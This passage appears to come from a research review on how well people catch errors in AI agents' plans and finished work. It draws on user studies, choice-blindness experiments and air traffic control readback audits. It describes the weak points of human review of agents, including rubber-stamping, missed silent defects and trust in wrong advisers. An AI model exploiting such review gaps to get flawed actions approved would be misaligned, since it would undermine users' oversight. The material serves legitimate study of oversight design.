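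The reviewer may also not bear the loss. A user who approves deleting the team's branches might lose two hours of work while colleagues lose 38, so skimming can be worth the risk for the user but not for the team. Rewards can change how hard people look. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewarding people for finding targets reduces the low-prevalence effect. Reviewers held responsible for the team's losses might likewise read more closely, though searching for shapes on a screen is very different from reading a plan.

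In practice, reviewers also don't know $p$ or $L$. They probably estimate $p$ from how often the agent has caused trouble before, and this estimate will tend to be too low because that record leaves out silent defects. An average $p$ can also mislead, because some plans are riskier than others. A user who knows that they typed a vague request in a hurry might put the chance of a misreading at 15%. Careful reading would then save about seven minutes on average, even if a misreading would waste only two hours, so it makes sense to skim most plans and read that one carefully.

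### Whether people notice that an assistant keeps being wrong

Experience should correct a bad estimate of $p$ if people find out when the assistant was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer.

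Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment (123 students) but not in the second (128 students). In both, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned this feedback at random. It was also a much harder test for the assistant, which had to talk people out of a correct answer they held with 95% confidence on average. The table shows how often participants switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question.

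| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people trusted the bad assistant less, but 61% of the unsure participants still followed it after four straight errors, compared with about 40% if they had switched at random. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference; even the gap between 38% and 48% was not significant.

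In the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with people on the first four questions, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. People rejected many of the false answers, but didn't conclude that the assistant was unreliable. In the exit survey they did rate the bad assistant as wrong more often than the good one, so some may have had suspicions they didn't act on.

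Trust started high and fell only when people learned of errors, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and build up. The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, without telling participants which was advising them. The model persuaded people 83% of the time and the humans 65%. A perfect record also helped the model more. On the last question, the model persuaded people 90% of the time after four correct answers and 55% after two, compared with 51% and 45% for the human advisers.

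Much of the persuasion in these experiments came from argument, but agents' plans usually don't include arguments meant to persuade the reader. When the third experiment replaced the conversation with one line naming an answer, and gave no feedback, only 16% to 19% of people switched. Users also know their own wishes better than these students knew physics. The feedback result is harder to dismiss, because someone whose agent deletes the wrong branches without any visible failure also gets no feedback. That person's task is also harder than the students', since a real agent is wrong only occasionally.

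Feedback brings people's expectations closer to the true base rate. This protects them from an assistant that is often wrong, but in visual search, where targets are rare, the same knowledge leads people to miss more of them.

### Telling reasonable delegation from bias

Rubber-stamping, as defined earlier, can be the right decision. If a user approves a file-renaming plan without reading it, a mistake would take a minute to fix, so it makes no sense to spend five minutes checking. A missed error doesn't prove bias, because even the best policy in the model lets some flawed plans through.

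Bias is the better explanation when people ignore contrary evidence they could check with almost no effort. Skitka's students were nearly in this position because accurate gauges were on the same screen as the wrong instructions. But looking at the gauges took attention from the joystick, and no real aircraft was at risk.

A more practical sign is whether users check plans more carefully when the stakes are higher. Someone who is delegating sensibly will slow down when a plan touches shared files, can't be undone, or follows a request they know was vague. Someone who spends four seconds on a plan to rename a file and four seconds on a plan to delete 14 branches from the shared server isn't taking the stakes into account. Approval rates don't distinguish these two users, but reading times for plans with different stakes could, as long as the users had some way to see which plan was dangerous.

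## Experiments on reviewing agents' plans and work

Several experiments have measured how often people catch flaws in an AI agent's plan or finished work. The results vary widely, partly because the experimenters counted very different things as flaws.

### Flawed and sound plans trusted equally

In the experiment by He and colleagues, half of the 248 participants could edit the agent's plan before it ran, by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. The other half had to take the plan as it was. Within each half, some participants approved or corrected every action as the agent carried out the plan, while the rest let it run on its own. The four groups had 60 to 64 people each. For each plan, everyone answered yes or no to whether they trusted that carrying it out could give a correct outcome.

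Three of the six plans were flawed. The table shows how many people trusted each plan in the two groups that could not edit, and how often the agent produced a correct result without human involvement.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
| Television repair | flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
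| Weekday alarms | sound | 94–97% | 95% |
| Return flights | sound | 84–87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, participants trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones. If distrust counts as rejection, the detection rate and the false alarm rate were both about 13%, so people would have done as well by rejecting one plan in eight at random. The three flawed plans were for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier. Ordinary caution about money should have lowered trust in these plans even if nobody spotted a flaw, but average trust was no lower.

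The flaws were odd, however. The currency plan included both trades but put them under one main step, and the software turned each main step into a single action, so the agent bought the euros but never sold the dollars. To catch this flaw, participants had to remember the formatting rule from a tutorial. The credit card plan lacked a step for looking up the full card number from its last five digits. The repair plan ended with a step for notifying the user, which matched none of the actions available to the agent.

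In all three cases the agent had understood what the person wanted. The credit card repayment usually went through, so trusting these plans wasn't always a mistake.

For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 23% of people who could correct each action but not edit the plan ended up with a correct trip. Most people in this group either missed the mismatch or failed to fix it, although they could compare the itinerary with the request.

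He and colleagues had expected editing to make people more critical of bad plans, but it didn't bring their trust any closer to the plans' quality. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and on average they lowered the three sound plans from the top score of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, correct results dropped from 89–95% to 75–82%. Editing clearly improved only the currency plan, and even then only 10–13% of participants got both trades through. People who could edit also found the work more demanding and frustrating, and felt less confident about the plans. One participant reported having "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

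Some of the apparent damage may come from the grading, which followed the literal wording of each request. In the flight task, with its mismatched dates, anyone who distrusted the plan to book tomorrow's flights was scored as wrong. In the alarm task, the request was to cancel Thursday's 7:30 a.m. alarm and change it to 8:00 p.m. A real person would more likely have meant 8:00 a.m., but a participant who made that correction would have lowered the plan's score. If some edits were like this, the experiment counted good reviewing as harm.

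The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and a current model would probably avoid all three flaws. But He and colleagues suspect that people trusted the bad plans because they were plausible: they were clearly structured and covered most of the request. Newer models are at least as good at writing such plans.

### Explanations that gave away the answer

People did much better in a preliminary study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The 30 participants judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. A conventional search program generated some of the plans, all of them correct. GPT-4o generated the rest, and half of those were wrong because the robot attempted something impossible, such as leaving a room it wasn't in, or because a ball ended up in the wrong place. Participants earned a bonus for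 accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones.

| Source of the plans | Plans judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Search program | 88% |
| GPT-4o alone | 76% |
| GPT-4o with explanations | 88% |
| GPT-4o with part of the plan rewritten | 69% |

The improvement from explanations was statistically significant. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each one told the participant whether the plan was correct and named the fault if it was wrong, such as a ball that the robot never moved. Participants read this before deciding, whereas they judged the plans from GPT-4o alone before learning the answer. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the experiments in which explanations led people to accept more wrong answers from an AI. It is more surprising that participants still got 12% wrong after being told the answer.

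An agent would presumably have fixed a plan it knew was wrong, so it would normally defend the plan in its explanation. The result therefore supports giving reviewers a reliable checker's verdict more strongly than it supports giving them the agent's reasons.

Even without explanations, participants judged 76% of GPT-4o's plans correctly, compared with 50% in He and colleagues' experiment. Half the plans were flawed in both experiments. The robot puzzle is easier to check because the screen shows where each ball starts and where it should end up, so people can trace the moves one at a time. In the credit card task, however, people had to guess how the software would turn a step into an action. A user checking for misread intent knows the goal, but the plan may not mention the detail the goal depends on.

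Letting people take part in the planning didn't help here either. Participants chose which of two steps GPT-4o should rewrite the plan from, then judged the new version. They were right slightly less often than with the original plans, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the revised plans had been corrected.

### Looking for the assumptions in a plan

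Writing tasks are more like the loose requests that people give agents than robot puzzles are. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for five writing tasks, along with drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. The plan for analysing product reviews had an inappropriate step, the one for reorganising council minutes left out an essential step, and the one for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps.

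The researchers designed these errors to look as if they came from misinterpreted requirements, overgeneralisation or incomplete reasoning. They resemble misread intent more closely than a formatting error in a currency plan does, although participants were still working from someone else's brief.

After a first look at the plan and draft, one group simply clicked to proceed. A second group picked a step and identified what the AI had assumed in including it, either from a list or in their own words. A third group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A fourth group did both exercises. Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the planted error.

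Feedback was less accurate on the flawed plans than on the sound ones. The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and the "what if" group accepted the most. Only the difference between these two groups was significant, so the experiment doesn't show that looking for assumptions is better than doing no exercise. Participants considered the "what if" exercise more helpful.

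Even the order of the groups is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, and it reverses the order. In that model, the odds of accurate feedback in the group that looked for assumptions were 0.45 times those in the group with no exercise. People also did better on flawed plans than on sound ones in the model, the opposite of the raw results. Accidentally swapping right and wrong answers in the analysis would produce both reversals, but Ghosh and colleagues attribute them to the adjustment. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence for or against the exercise.

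Participants also had the finished draft, where they could notice that a step was missing, whereas someone approving a coding agent's plan usually has no draft to check.

### Finished answers and reasonable-looking steps

In three web-browsing studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reviewers had more information than a plan provides, because the agent had already done the work and recorded each step. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

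In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, could edit the agent's plans, and could take over the browser. They still got wrong results in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer. The agent had understood the question in these runs, so the guessed price was a factual error, not a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

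Some participants had doubts but let the agent carry on. One saw that it wasn't using the official website and thought this seemed to defeat the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway. Others changed their minds about what they wanted. One noticed the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided five would do. Several added requirements after seeing what the agent had produced. A reviewer who approves a plan before work starts may not yet know they will want these additions.

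The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task, with the full record always available. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A text summary explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. The third display listed requirements and assumptions. The requirements were a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be right, such as a train search covering only Fridays if the user asked about a Friday. The assumptions were choices the agent had made, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

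| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 minutes |
| Text with linked evidence | 52% | 83% | 5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 minutes |

These differences may come from the tasks rather than the displays, because each display had its own three tasks and some may have been easier than others. The percentages for wrong answers are also based on only 23 judgments per display.

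When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or resembled what they would have done. But an agent can follow a sensible process and still misread a page. A plan shown before the work starts is almost all process, so a reviewer who judges it by whether the steps seem reasonable is relying on the same weak evidence.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that combined requirements and assumptions with links into the full record. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this interface and four with a basic one. Half the answers were wrong. The new interface reduced the average time to identify a wrong answer from 271 to 230 seconds. Overall accuracy was 73% with the basic interface and 77% with the new one.

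The small gain in accuracy did not come from catching more errors. The average confidence ratings that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each kind of judgment make it possible to work out the underlying counts:

| | Basic interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

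The detection rate was 54% with both interfaces. People rejected some correct answers with the old interface but none with the new one. They were also more confident with the new one when they missed an error, though with so few judgments this difference is only just distinguishable from chance. One possible cause of the higher confidence is the checklist, which showed a green tick beside each completed requirement. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's record, so requirements the agent had wrongly reported meeting also got a tick.

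The list of assumptions may deserve a better test than this study. Participants pointed out that the list would be more useful in daily life, and three disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them for a task of their own. In the study, however, they had to judge each answer against a fixed key with its own built-in assumptions. For example, the key for a task on shipping prices was based on the assumption that the parcel wasn't going to a home address. A participant who objected to that assumption would have been wrong according to the key, even though the same objection would have been good reviewing if the request had been their own.

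Diagrams of an agent's steps can help people review its work. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of agents reviewed finished runs in which either the request or the agent was at fault. They understood the runs better and detected more errors with an editable diagram of the workflow than without it. Those who checked a run successfully mostly did so by comparing several kinds of evidence. Someone reviewing a plan has fewer kinds to compare because there is no output yet.

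### Code that passed its tests

Reviewers of an agent's code can at least run it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how 36 programmers used that opportunity. Each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent that wrote a function directly into their file. In two tasks, the code was correct. In another two, it had an obvious fault that made the automatic tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the tests despite a silent defect that broke a requirement. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

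The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were only slightly more confident when they succeeded.

Few of them had skipped checking altogether. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 reviews got:

| Stage | Reviews that reached it |
|---|---|
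| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that would expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more in other ways, one through general checking and one by reading the code. The biggest drop came between the first two stages. In 23 reviews, people only reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to check its work without saying what to look for. In five others, they produced output that revealed the defect but didn't understand what it meant.

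One task shows why general checking fails. The code was supposed to add up gym members' charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds, and the supplied example did not reveal the error. A programmer could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. They had to ask how refunds might go wrong to think of that test.

Programmers who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair. Those who fixed the defect also spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), which fits with stopping to read and think. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would fix the defect.

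Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups were small. The less experienced programmers were no less confident. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect, so programming skill seems to have made the difference.

#### After a visible failure

Programmers seemed to review more carefully after a visible failure, at least briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this as a sign that scrutiny fades after a single success. The difference remained significant after they adjusted for task difficulty, but the group with a correct task in between contained only six people.

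Another reason for caution is that programmers who met the silent defect *before* the visible failure in a round fixed 39%. If a failure made people more careful for only one task, the detection rate should then have returned to about 39%. A drop to 9% would mean that a failure followed by a success leaves people much less careful than before. That is possible, but chance variation among six people seems a likelier explanation for much of the gap.

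Seeing their results may have helped participants more. After the first three tasks, they learned how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They checked about as often, but more of their checks led them to the defect. Practice and suspicion may also explain some of the improvement, since one participant concluded that the questions might contain a trap.

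### Which of the errors were misread intent

The average of 39% also hides large differences between the six silent defects.

| What the agent's code did | Fixed by |
|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 |
| Dropped gym members from some of the classes they attended | 3 of 12 |
| Kept a machine's first status reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 |
| Kept the first waitlist request in the file instead of the earliest one made | 5 of 11 |
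| Listed "HIIT" and "hiit" as separate tags | 6 of 12 |
| Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

Some of these errors could pass for misunderstandings, but they were failures to follow instructions, because the participants had a written brief that set out the requirements. An agent might, for example, think that "first request" means the first in the file, or that a class ending at ten clashes with one starting at ten. Programmers nearly always missed the merged classes but usually caught the ignored refunds, so errors that look like misreadings don't share a single detection rate.

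The other experiments have the same limitation to different degrees:

| Study | Errors that people had to detect | Closest case to misread intent |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Steps the software could not carry out properly | Flights tomorrow for a meeting next Wednesday, scored as correct |
| Chen and colleagues | Impossible moves and balls in the wrong room | None |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Wrong, missing or irrelevant steps | Planted steps that could come from misreading the brief |
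| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Wrong answers to factual questions | An unstated assumption about where the family lived, not scored as an error |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that broke a written requirement | "First" request taken to mean first in the file |

The researchers set the tasks in the two clearest cases, the flights and the aquarium. Participants in the first aquarium study also ran one task of their own, and one who wanted restaurant recommendations wished the agent had asked about budget and diet. But the researchers didn't plant any misreadings in the tasks participants chose, so we can't calculate a detection rate from them.

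It isn't clear whether people would do better or worse with their own requests. They would know what they had meant, but the programmers could compare the code with a brief that listed every requirement, and they still missed most of the silent defects. A user who typed "clean up old branches" has only those four words to compare with the plan, and the request doesn't mention the server either.

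## Do people notice when their own instructions come back changed?

In nearly all of those experiments, people checked an agent's work against a brief that someone else had written. Two other lines of research are closer to the situation of an agent's user, who wrote the instructions. Psychologists have secretly altered people's choices and shown them the altered versions, and aviation researchers have studied air traffic controllers listening to pilots read back the instructions they were given.

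### Choices swapped in secret

In an experiment published in 2005, Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenters used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people noticed only 13% of these swaps as they happened. Those who missed a swap showed what psychologists call choice blindness, giving detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made.

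People notice changes more often when they already hold a view. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had people fill in a survey on moral questions, then secretly reversed the meaning of some answers. According to Wu, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals. Some of those who didn't notice defended the opposite of their original position.

Wu tried the same trick with AI-written text. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 short conversations and picked the better of two AI responses. For half of the conversations, the next page showed the response they had picked and asked them to justify their choice in writing. In four cases per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, under a heading stating that they had selected it. The two responses no longer appeared side by side, so participants had to rely on memory.

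They detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people detected none. The other 11 accounted for all 18 detections.

Given two answers about why people call Lucifer the "morning star", one participant picked the one saying that people had linked the devil with Venus, which shines like a star in the morning sky. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer for its "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness as an example.

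Many of the choices were probably close calls. Participants agreed with other people's earlier ratings of these responses only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Wu also allowed pairs that differed in as little as about a tenth of their text, so some of the swaps may have changed little that anyone would care about.

### Noticing without objecting

The 9% figure counts only people who wrote that the response on the page wasn't the one they had selected, not those who only criticised its quality. In a questionnaire at the end, nine people who hadn't objected to any of their swaps described the manipulation. Including the 11 who had objected at least once, 20 of the 50 people showed some awareness of it.

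Some people may notice a swap and keep quiet, which psychologists call covert detection. Wu cites pupil-size measurements by Grassi and colleagues (2025) as evidence of this. Participants might assume they had clicked the wrong button, or not want to make trouble over a task that pays by the piece. But a description written afterwards is weaker evidence that someone noticed than an objection at the time, because being asked about the experiment may have led some people to work out what had happened.

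Other participants wrote justifications that matched their original choice instead of the text in front of them. Wu interprets this as a sign of implicit memory for the choice. These participants may also have barely read the page and written what they already had in mind. A user could approve a restatement the same way, by remembering the request and assuming the text on the screen matches it.

Wu argues that covert detection makes no difference to a company collecting ratings, because someone who notices a swap and says nothing leaves the same wrong rating as someone who never noticed. Similarly, a plan goes ahead if the user approves it, whether or not they noticed a change. The difference matters more when choosing a fix, because users who spotted something odd need an easy way to question it, while those who didn't need a clearer text.

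### How a swap differs from a misreading

Wu's 9% is a poor estimate of how often users would notice that an agent had misread them. Users might notice more often, because they care more about their own tasks than Wu's participants cared about strangers' conversations with a chatbot. A request that matters to the user may be more like a moral opinion than a preference between two chatbot answers. Wu's participants were also asked to justify the response, not to check it, whereas an approval screen at least prompts the user to look for mistakes.

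On the other hand, Wu's participants had just read both responses, so they could have recognised the one they had rejected. A user whose agent has misread a request may never have thought of the agent's interpretation. A swap also replaces the whole text, whereas a misreading may change only one word, or none, as in the branch-deletion example.

Swaps can also change what people want afterwards. In later experiments that Wu cites, people's preferences shifted towards faces they had been led to believe they had chosen, and secretly reversing their answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. If restatements have a similar effect, a user who accepts a slightly wrong one may come to see it as what they asked for. They would then be less likely to object to the finished work, and satisfaction surveys would understate how often the agent misread their instructions.

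### Pilots repeat and controllers listen

Air traffic control has a formal routine for catching misunderstandings. A controller gives an instruction, such as a new altitude, and the pilot repeats it. The controller listens to this readback and corrects any mistakes. Like an agent's user, the controller gave the instruction and knows what they meant by it.

Researchers working for the US Federal Aviation Administration measured how well the routine works by reviewing tapes of ordinary radio traffic. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered aircraft travelling between airports, as did *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017). *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered take-offs and landings. *An Analysis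 of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered the approach controllers who guide aircraft in the area around an airport.

| Setting | Hours of tape | Instructions | Readback errors | Errors the controller corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route, 1993 | 47 | 3,576 | 27 (0.8%) | 24 (89%) |
| Tower, 1994 | 48 | 8,444 | 19 (0.2%) | 12 (63%) |
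| Approach, 1996 | 48 | 9,409 | 81 (0.9%) | 49 (60%) |
| En route, 2017 | 10 | 1,169 | 9 (0.8%) | 7 (78%) |

Across the four studies, air traffic controllers corrected 92 of 136 errors (68%). They corrected only half of the errors on the frequencies used to direct aircraft on the ground, according to *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998).

These rates are much higher than those for swapped choices, as one would expect. Controllers know they are supposed to check, they gave the instruction seconds earlier, and a mistake can endanger lives and damage their careers. One controller complained of losing certification after missing one of about a hundred readbacks in a busy period. Even so, controllers let about a third of the errors pass. However, they hear each readback only once and are often already planning the next instruction, which are disadvantages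 an agent's user doesn't have.

The gap between 89% and 60% may reflect how busy controllers are in different settings. Cardosi and colleagues suggested workload as an explanation in 1998, but noted that tapes don't show what else a controller was doing. Some of the numbers are also small, and controllers in the 1993 study missed only three errors.

A readback also protects only against misunderstandings that the pilot repeats. In the tower study, about a third of messages got no readback, only a "roger", another brief acknowledgement or a click of the microphone. Practice seems to have improved since then, at least near airports. Approach pilots gave full readbacks 60% of the time in the 1996 study and more than 82% in 2004, according to Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix.

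#### What counts as an error

Later audits reported more errors, seemingly mainly because they counted errors differently. In *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) found errors in 151 of 3,799 en route readbacks (4.0%), but they counted slang as an error, such as "nineteen zip" for the radio frequency 119.0. A controller may understand "nineteen zip" perfectly well and see no reason to correct it.

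Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, cite an even more extreme result from approach control, where 6% of readbacks contained errors and 92% of those errors went uncorrected. They caution that differences in method may explain it. A controller who corrected every harmless variation would score very well on this measure but tie up the radio. For the same reason, researchers who measure how often users catch an agent's misreadings need to decide which differences would have mattered to the user.

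#### Errors that do no visible harm

Controllers may rarely learn about the errors they miss, because most have no visible consequences. Chen, Kopald and colleagues estimate that one in 163,000 missed errors near towers leads to a runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without authorisation.

This estimate probably makes missed errors look safer than they are. It assumes that 500 towers with two radio frequencies each produce one error per frequency every hour, day and night, for six years. But the tape studies left out quiet periods such as the middle of the night, and the 1994 tower study found only 19 errors in 48 hours, less than one every two hours. Fewer errors with the same number of incursions would mean that each missed error is more dangerous. Even if the risk is ten times as high as the estimate, a controller could miss errors for years without causing an incursion.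 An agent's user may get just as little feedback if most misreadings are harmless.

### Which errors get through

In the approach study, how often controllers missed an error depended heavily on the kind of information. They missed 16 of 29 wrong headings and 5 of 10 wrong speeds, but only 5 of 21 wrong radio frequencies and 3 of 14 wrong altitudes. Cardosi, Brett and Han suggest that errors in frequencies and altitudes are easier to catch because controllers assign the same ones repeatedly, so an unfamiliar value stands out. If the same is true when users review agents' plans, they should more easily notice a plan that departs from their routine, such as one that sends a weekly report to a new address. They should find it harder to notice when they asked for something unusual and the agent planned the routine version instead.

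In one case, a controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and slow to 210 knots. The pilot read back a speed of 310 and a heading of 210, and the controller didn't notice the swap. An agent's plan could similarly mention every item in the request but mix up what to do with each. For example, a user who asks an agent to archive the 2024 files and delete the 2023 ones might recognise every word of a plan that does the reverse.

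A controller who catches one error can still miss another. In the 1993 study, a pilot read back a speed of 300 knots instead of 200 and also got the air pressure setting wrong. The controller corrected the pressure setting, which came last, but not the speed. A controller in the 1998 analysis reported catching a pilot's mistake about when to turn but missing that the pilot had repeated an altitude of 10,000 feet as 13,000. Users who correct one detail of an agent's plan may likewise feel that they have checked the plan.

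### Hearing what one expects

It is seldom clear from tapes why someone misheard. To find out, Cardosi, Falzarano and Han analyzed 386 reports that pilots and controllers had filed voluntarily between 1991 and 1996, usually about their own mistakes. People mostly report errors that had consequences, so the percentages in this analysis are not rates for ordinary traffic. The reports also depend on what people remembered and what they thought went wrong.

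In 13% of the reports, pilots had heard what they expected or wanted to hear. One crew asked to fly directly to a navigation point and thought the controller had answered "when able", when the answer was "unable". The two sound alike, and the crew was hoping for permission. The pilot replied with only the flight number, so the controller had no chance to notice the misunderstanding.

A second listener doesn't necessarily help if they share the expectation. Another crew expected to land on runway 18 right, partly because of construction on 18 left during recent flights. When the controller apparently cleared them for 18 left, everyone in the cockpit heard "right", although they were all wearing headsets. A colleague who works on the same project as an agent's user and shares their assumptions might misread a restatement just as the user does.

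Controllers also usually expect to hear a correct readback, because more than 99% are correct. Cardosi and colleagues think this expectation is a basic reason why controllers miss the errors. This fits with the visual search experiments, in which people missed more targets when targets were rare. The explanations differ slightly, though, because a searcher who expects to find nothing may stop looking too soon, whereas a controller may listen to the whole readback and mishear a wrong number as the right one.

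Experience doesn't seem to stop pilots from mishearing instructions. One pilot reported that after 27 years of flying, it was getting easier to hear things in an instruction that weren't there. Cardosi and colleagues doubt that telling conscientious professionals to pay attention would help. They recommend instead that controllers emphasise instructions that differ from what the pilot has been told to expect, for instance by saying the new runway twice.

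Unlike a controller, who can tell which runway a pilot expects, an agent usually can't tell what the user expects. The agent could still emphasise the choices that people often get wrong, such as whether a change affects only the user's own files.

### When a correct readback repeats the controller's mistake

In some of the reports, the pilot heard and repeated the instruction correctly, but the controller had meant to say something else and didn't notice the mistake in the readback. Cardosi and colleagues call this a "Hearback Type II" error. They found 73 reports of this kind, although a few involved a controller overlooking a problem in a pilot's stated intentions.

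One controller gave a heading of 200 degrees instead of 50 and didn't notice the mistake when the pilot repeated it. Another told a pilot to turn right but meant left. A third cleared an aircraft to descend to 24,000 feet, believing they had said 28,000. In 32% of the Type II reports, aircraft ended up closer together than the rules allow.

These cases are especially relevant to misread intent. The controllers knew what they wanted, and the readback explicitly contradicted it. Presumably they heard their intention in the pilot's words, which would be another case of egocentric interpretation. A user who types something other than what they meant to tell an agent is in the same position. If the agent repeats the request faithfully, the user has a chance to catch the slip, but may see only what they meant to type.

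The reports don't show how often controllers notice such slips, because a controller who noticed one would have corrected it and had nothing to report. Most of the reports named no contributing factor, and 11% mentioned the controller's workload.

Cardosi and colleagues advise controllers to compare each readback with their written notes about the flight, which helps only if the notes are right. One controller gave an aircraft an altitude meant for another, then entered the same wrong altitude in the aircraft's data block, the label that identifies it on the radar screen. The readback would have matched that record. Similarly, comparing an agent's restatement with the original request won't reveal a mistake in the request itself.

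### Why a short readback is easier to check

Checking a pilot's readback should still be easier than checking an agent's restatement in free prose. In the 1993 study, 78% of instructions contained only one or two pieces of information, and each piece usually had a single correct value. A controller who has just given a heading and an altitude also knows to listen for both, so it is obvious when one is missing. An agent's fluent paragraph can leave out "local" or "remote" and still read as complete.

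Long messages also give people more chances to make mistakes. Instructions with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of those in the 1993 study but accounted for 26% of the readback errors. The tower study found no such pattern, probably because pilots can predict much of a long message at an airport they know. These figures concern pilots repeating instructions, not controllers checking them, but a controller checking five items also has more to remember.

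Even a short message can be misunderstood if its words are ambiguous, as in one incident in the 1998 analysis. A controller handling more than 17 aircraft told one to turn left to heading 270. The pilot answered, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller took this to mean a turn from heading 310 to heading 270, but the pilot had understood 270 as an altitude, 27,000 feet, and was leaving 31,000. The aircraft descended and came too close to other traffic.

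The pilot's reply fitted both readings, as did the polished restatement about old branches. Saying "descending" or "heading" would have revealed the problem at once. Cardosi and colleagues therefore recommend that pilots always name what a number refers to, so that an altitude isn't mistaken for a heading. An agent can apply the same rule by naming the kind of thing it will act on. For example, "delete the 14 customer accounts" is clearer than "remove the 14 customers", which could also mean taking them off a mailing list.

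Even coded readbacks usually aren't word for word. In the 2009 audit, only 29% of readbacks were correct and included every standard word, while 67% were correct except for an omission, usually of a word such as "point" in a radio frequency. Chen, Kopald and colleagues examined 150 exchanges between pilots and ground controllers at Kennedy airport in New York to design software that would alert controllers to errors. They found that the hard part was deciding which differences mattered. In one exchange, the pilot didn't repeat an instruction to turn right onto a taxiway, and the controller let it go, possibly because turning right was the only sensible way to reach the destination.

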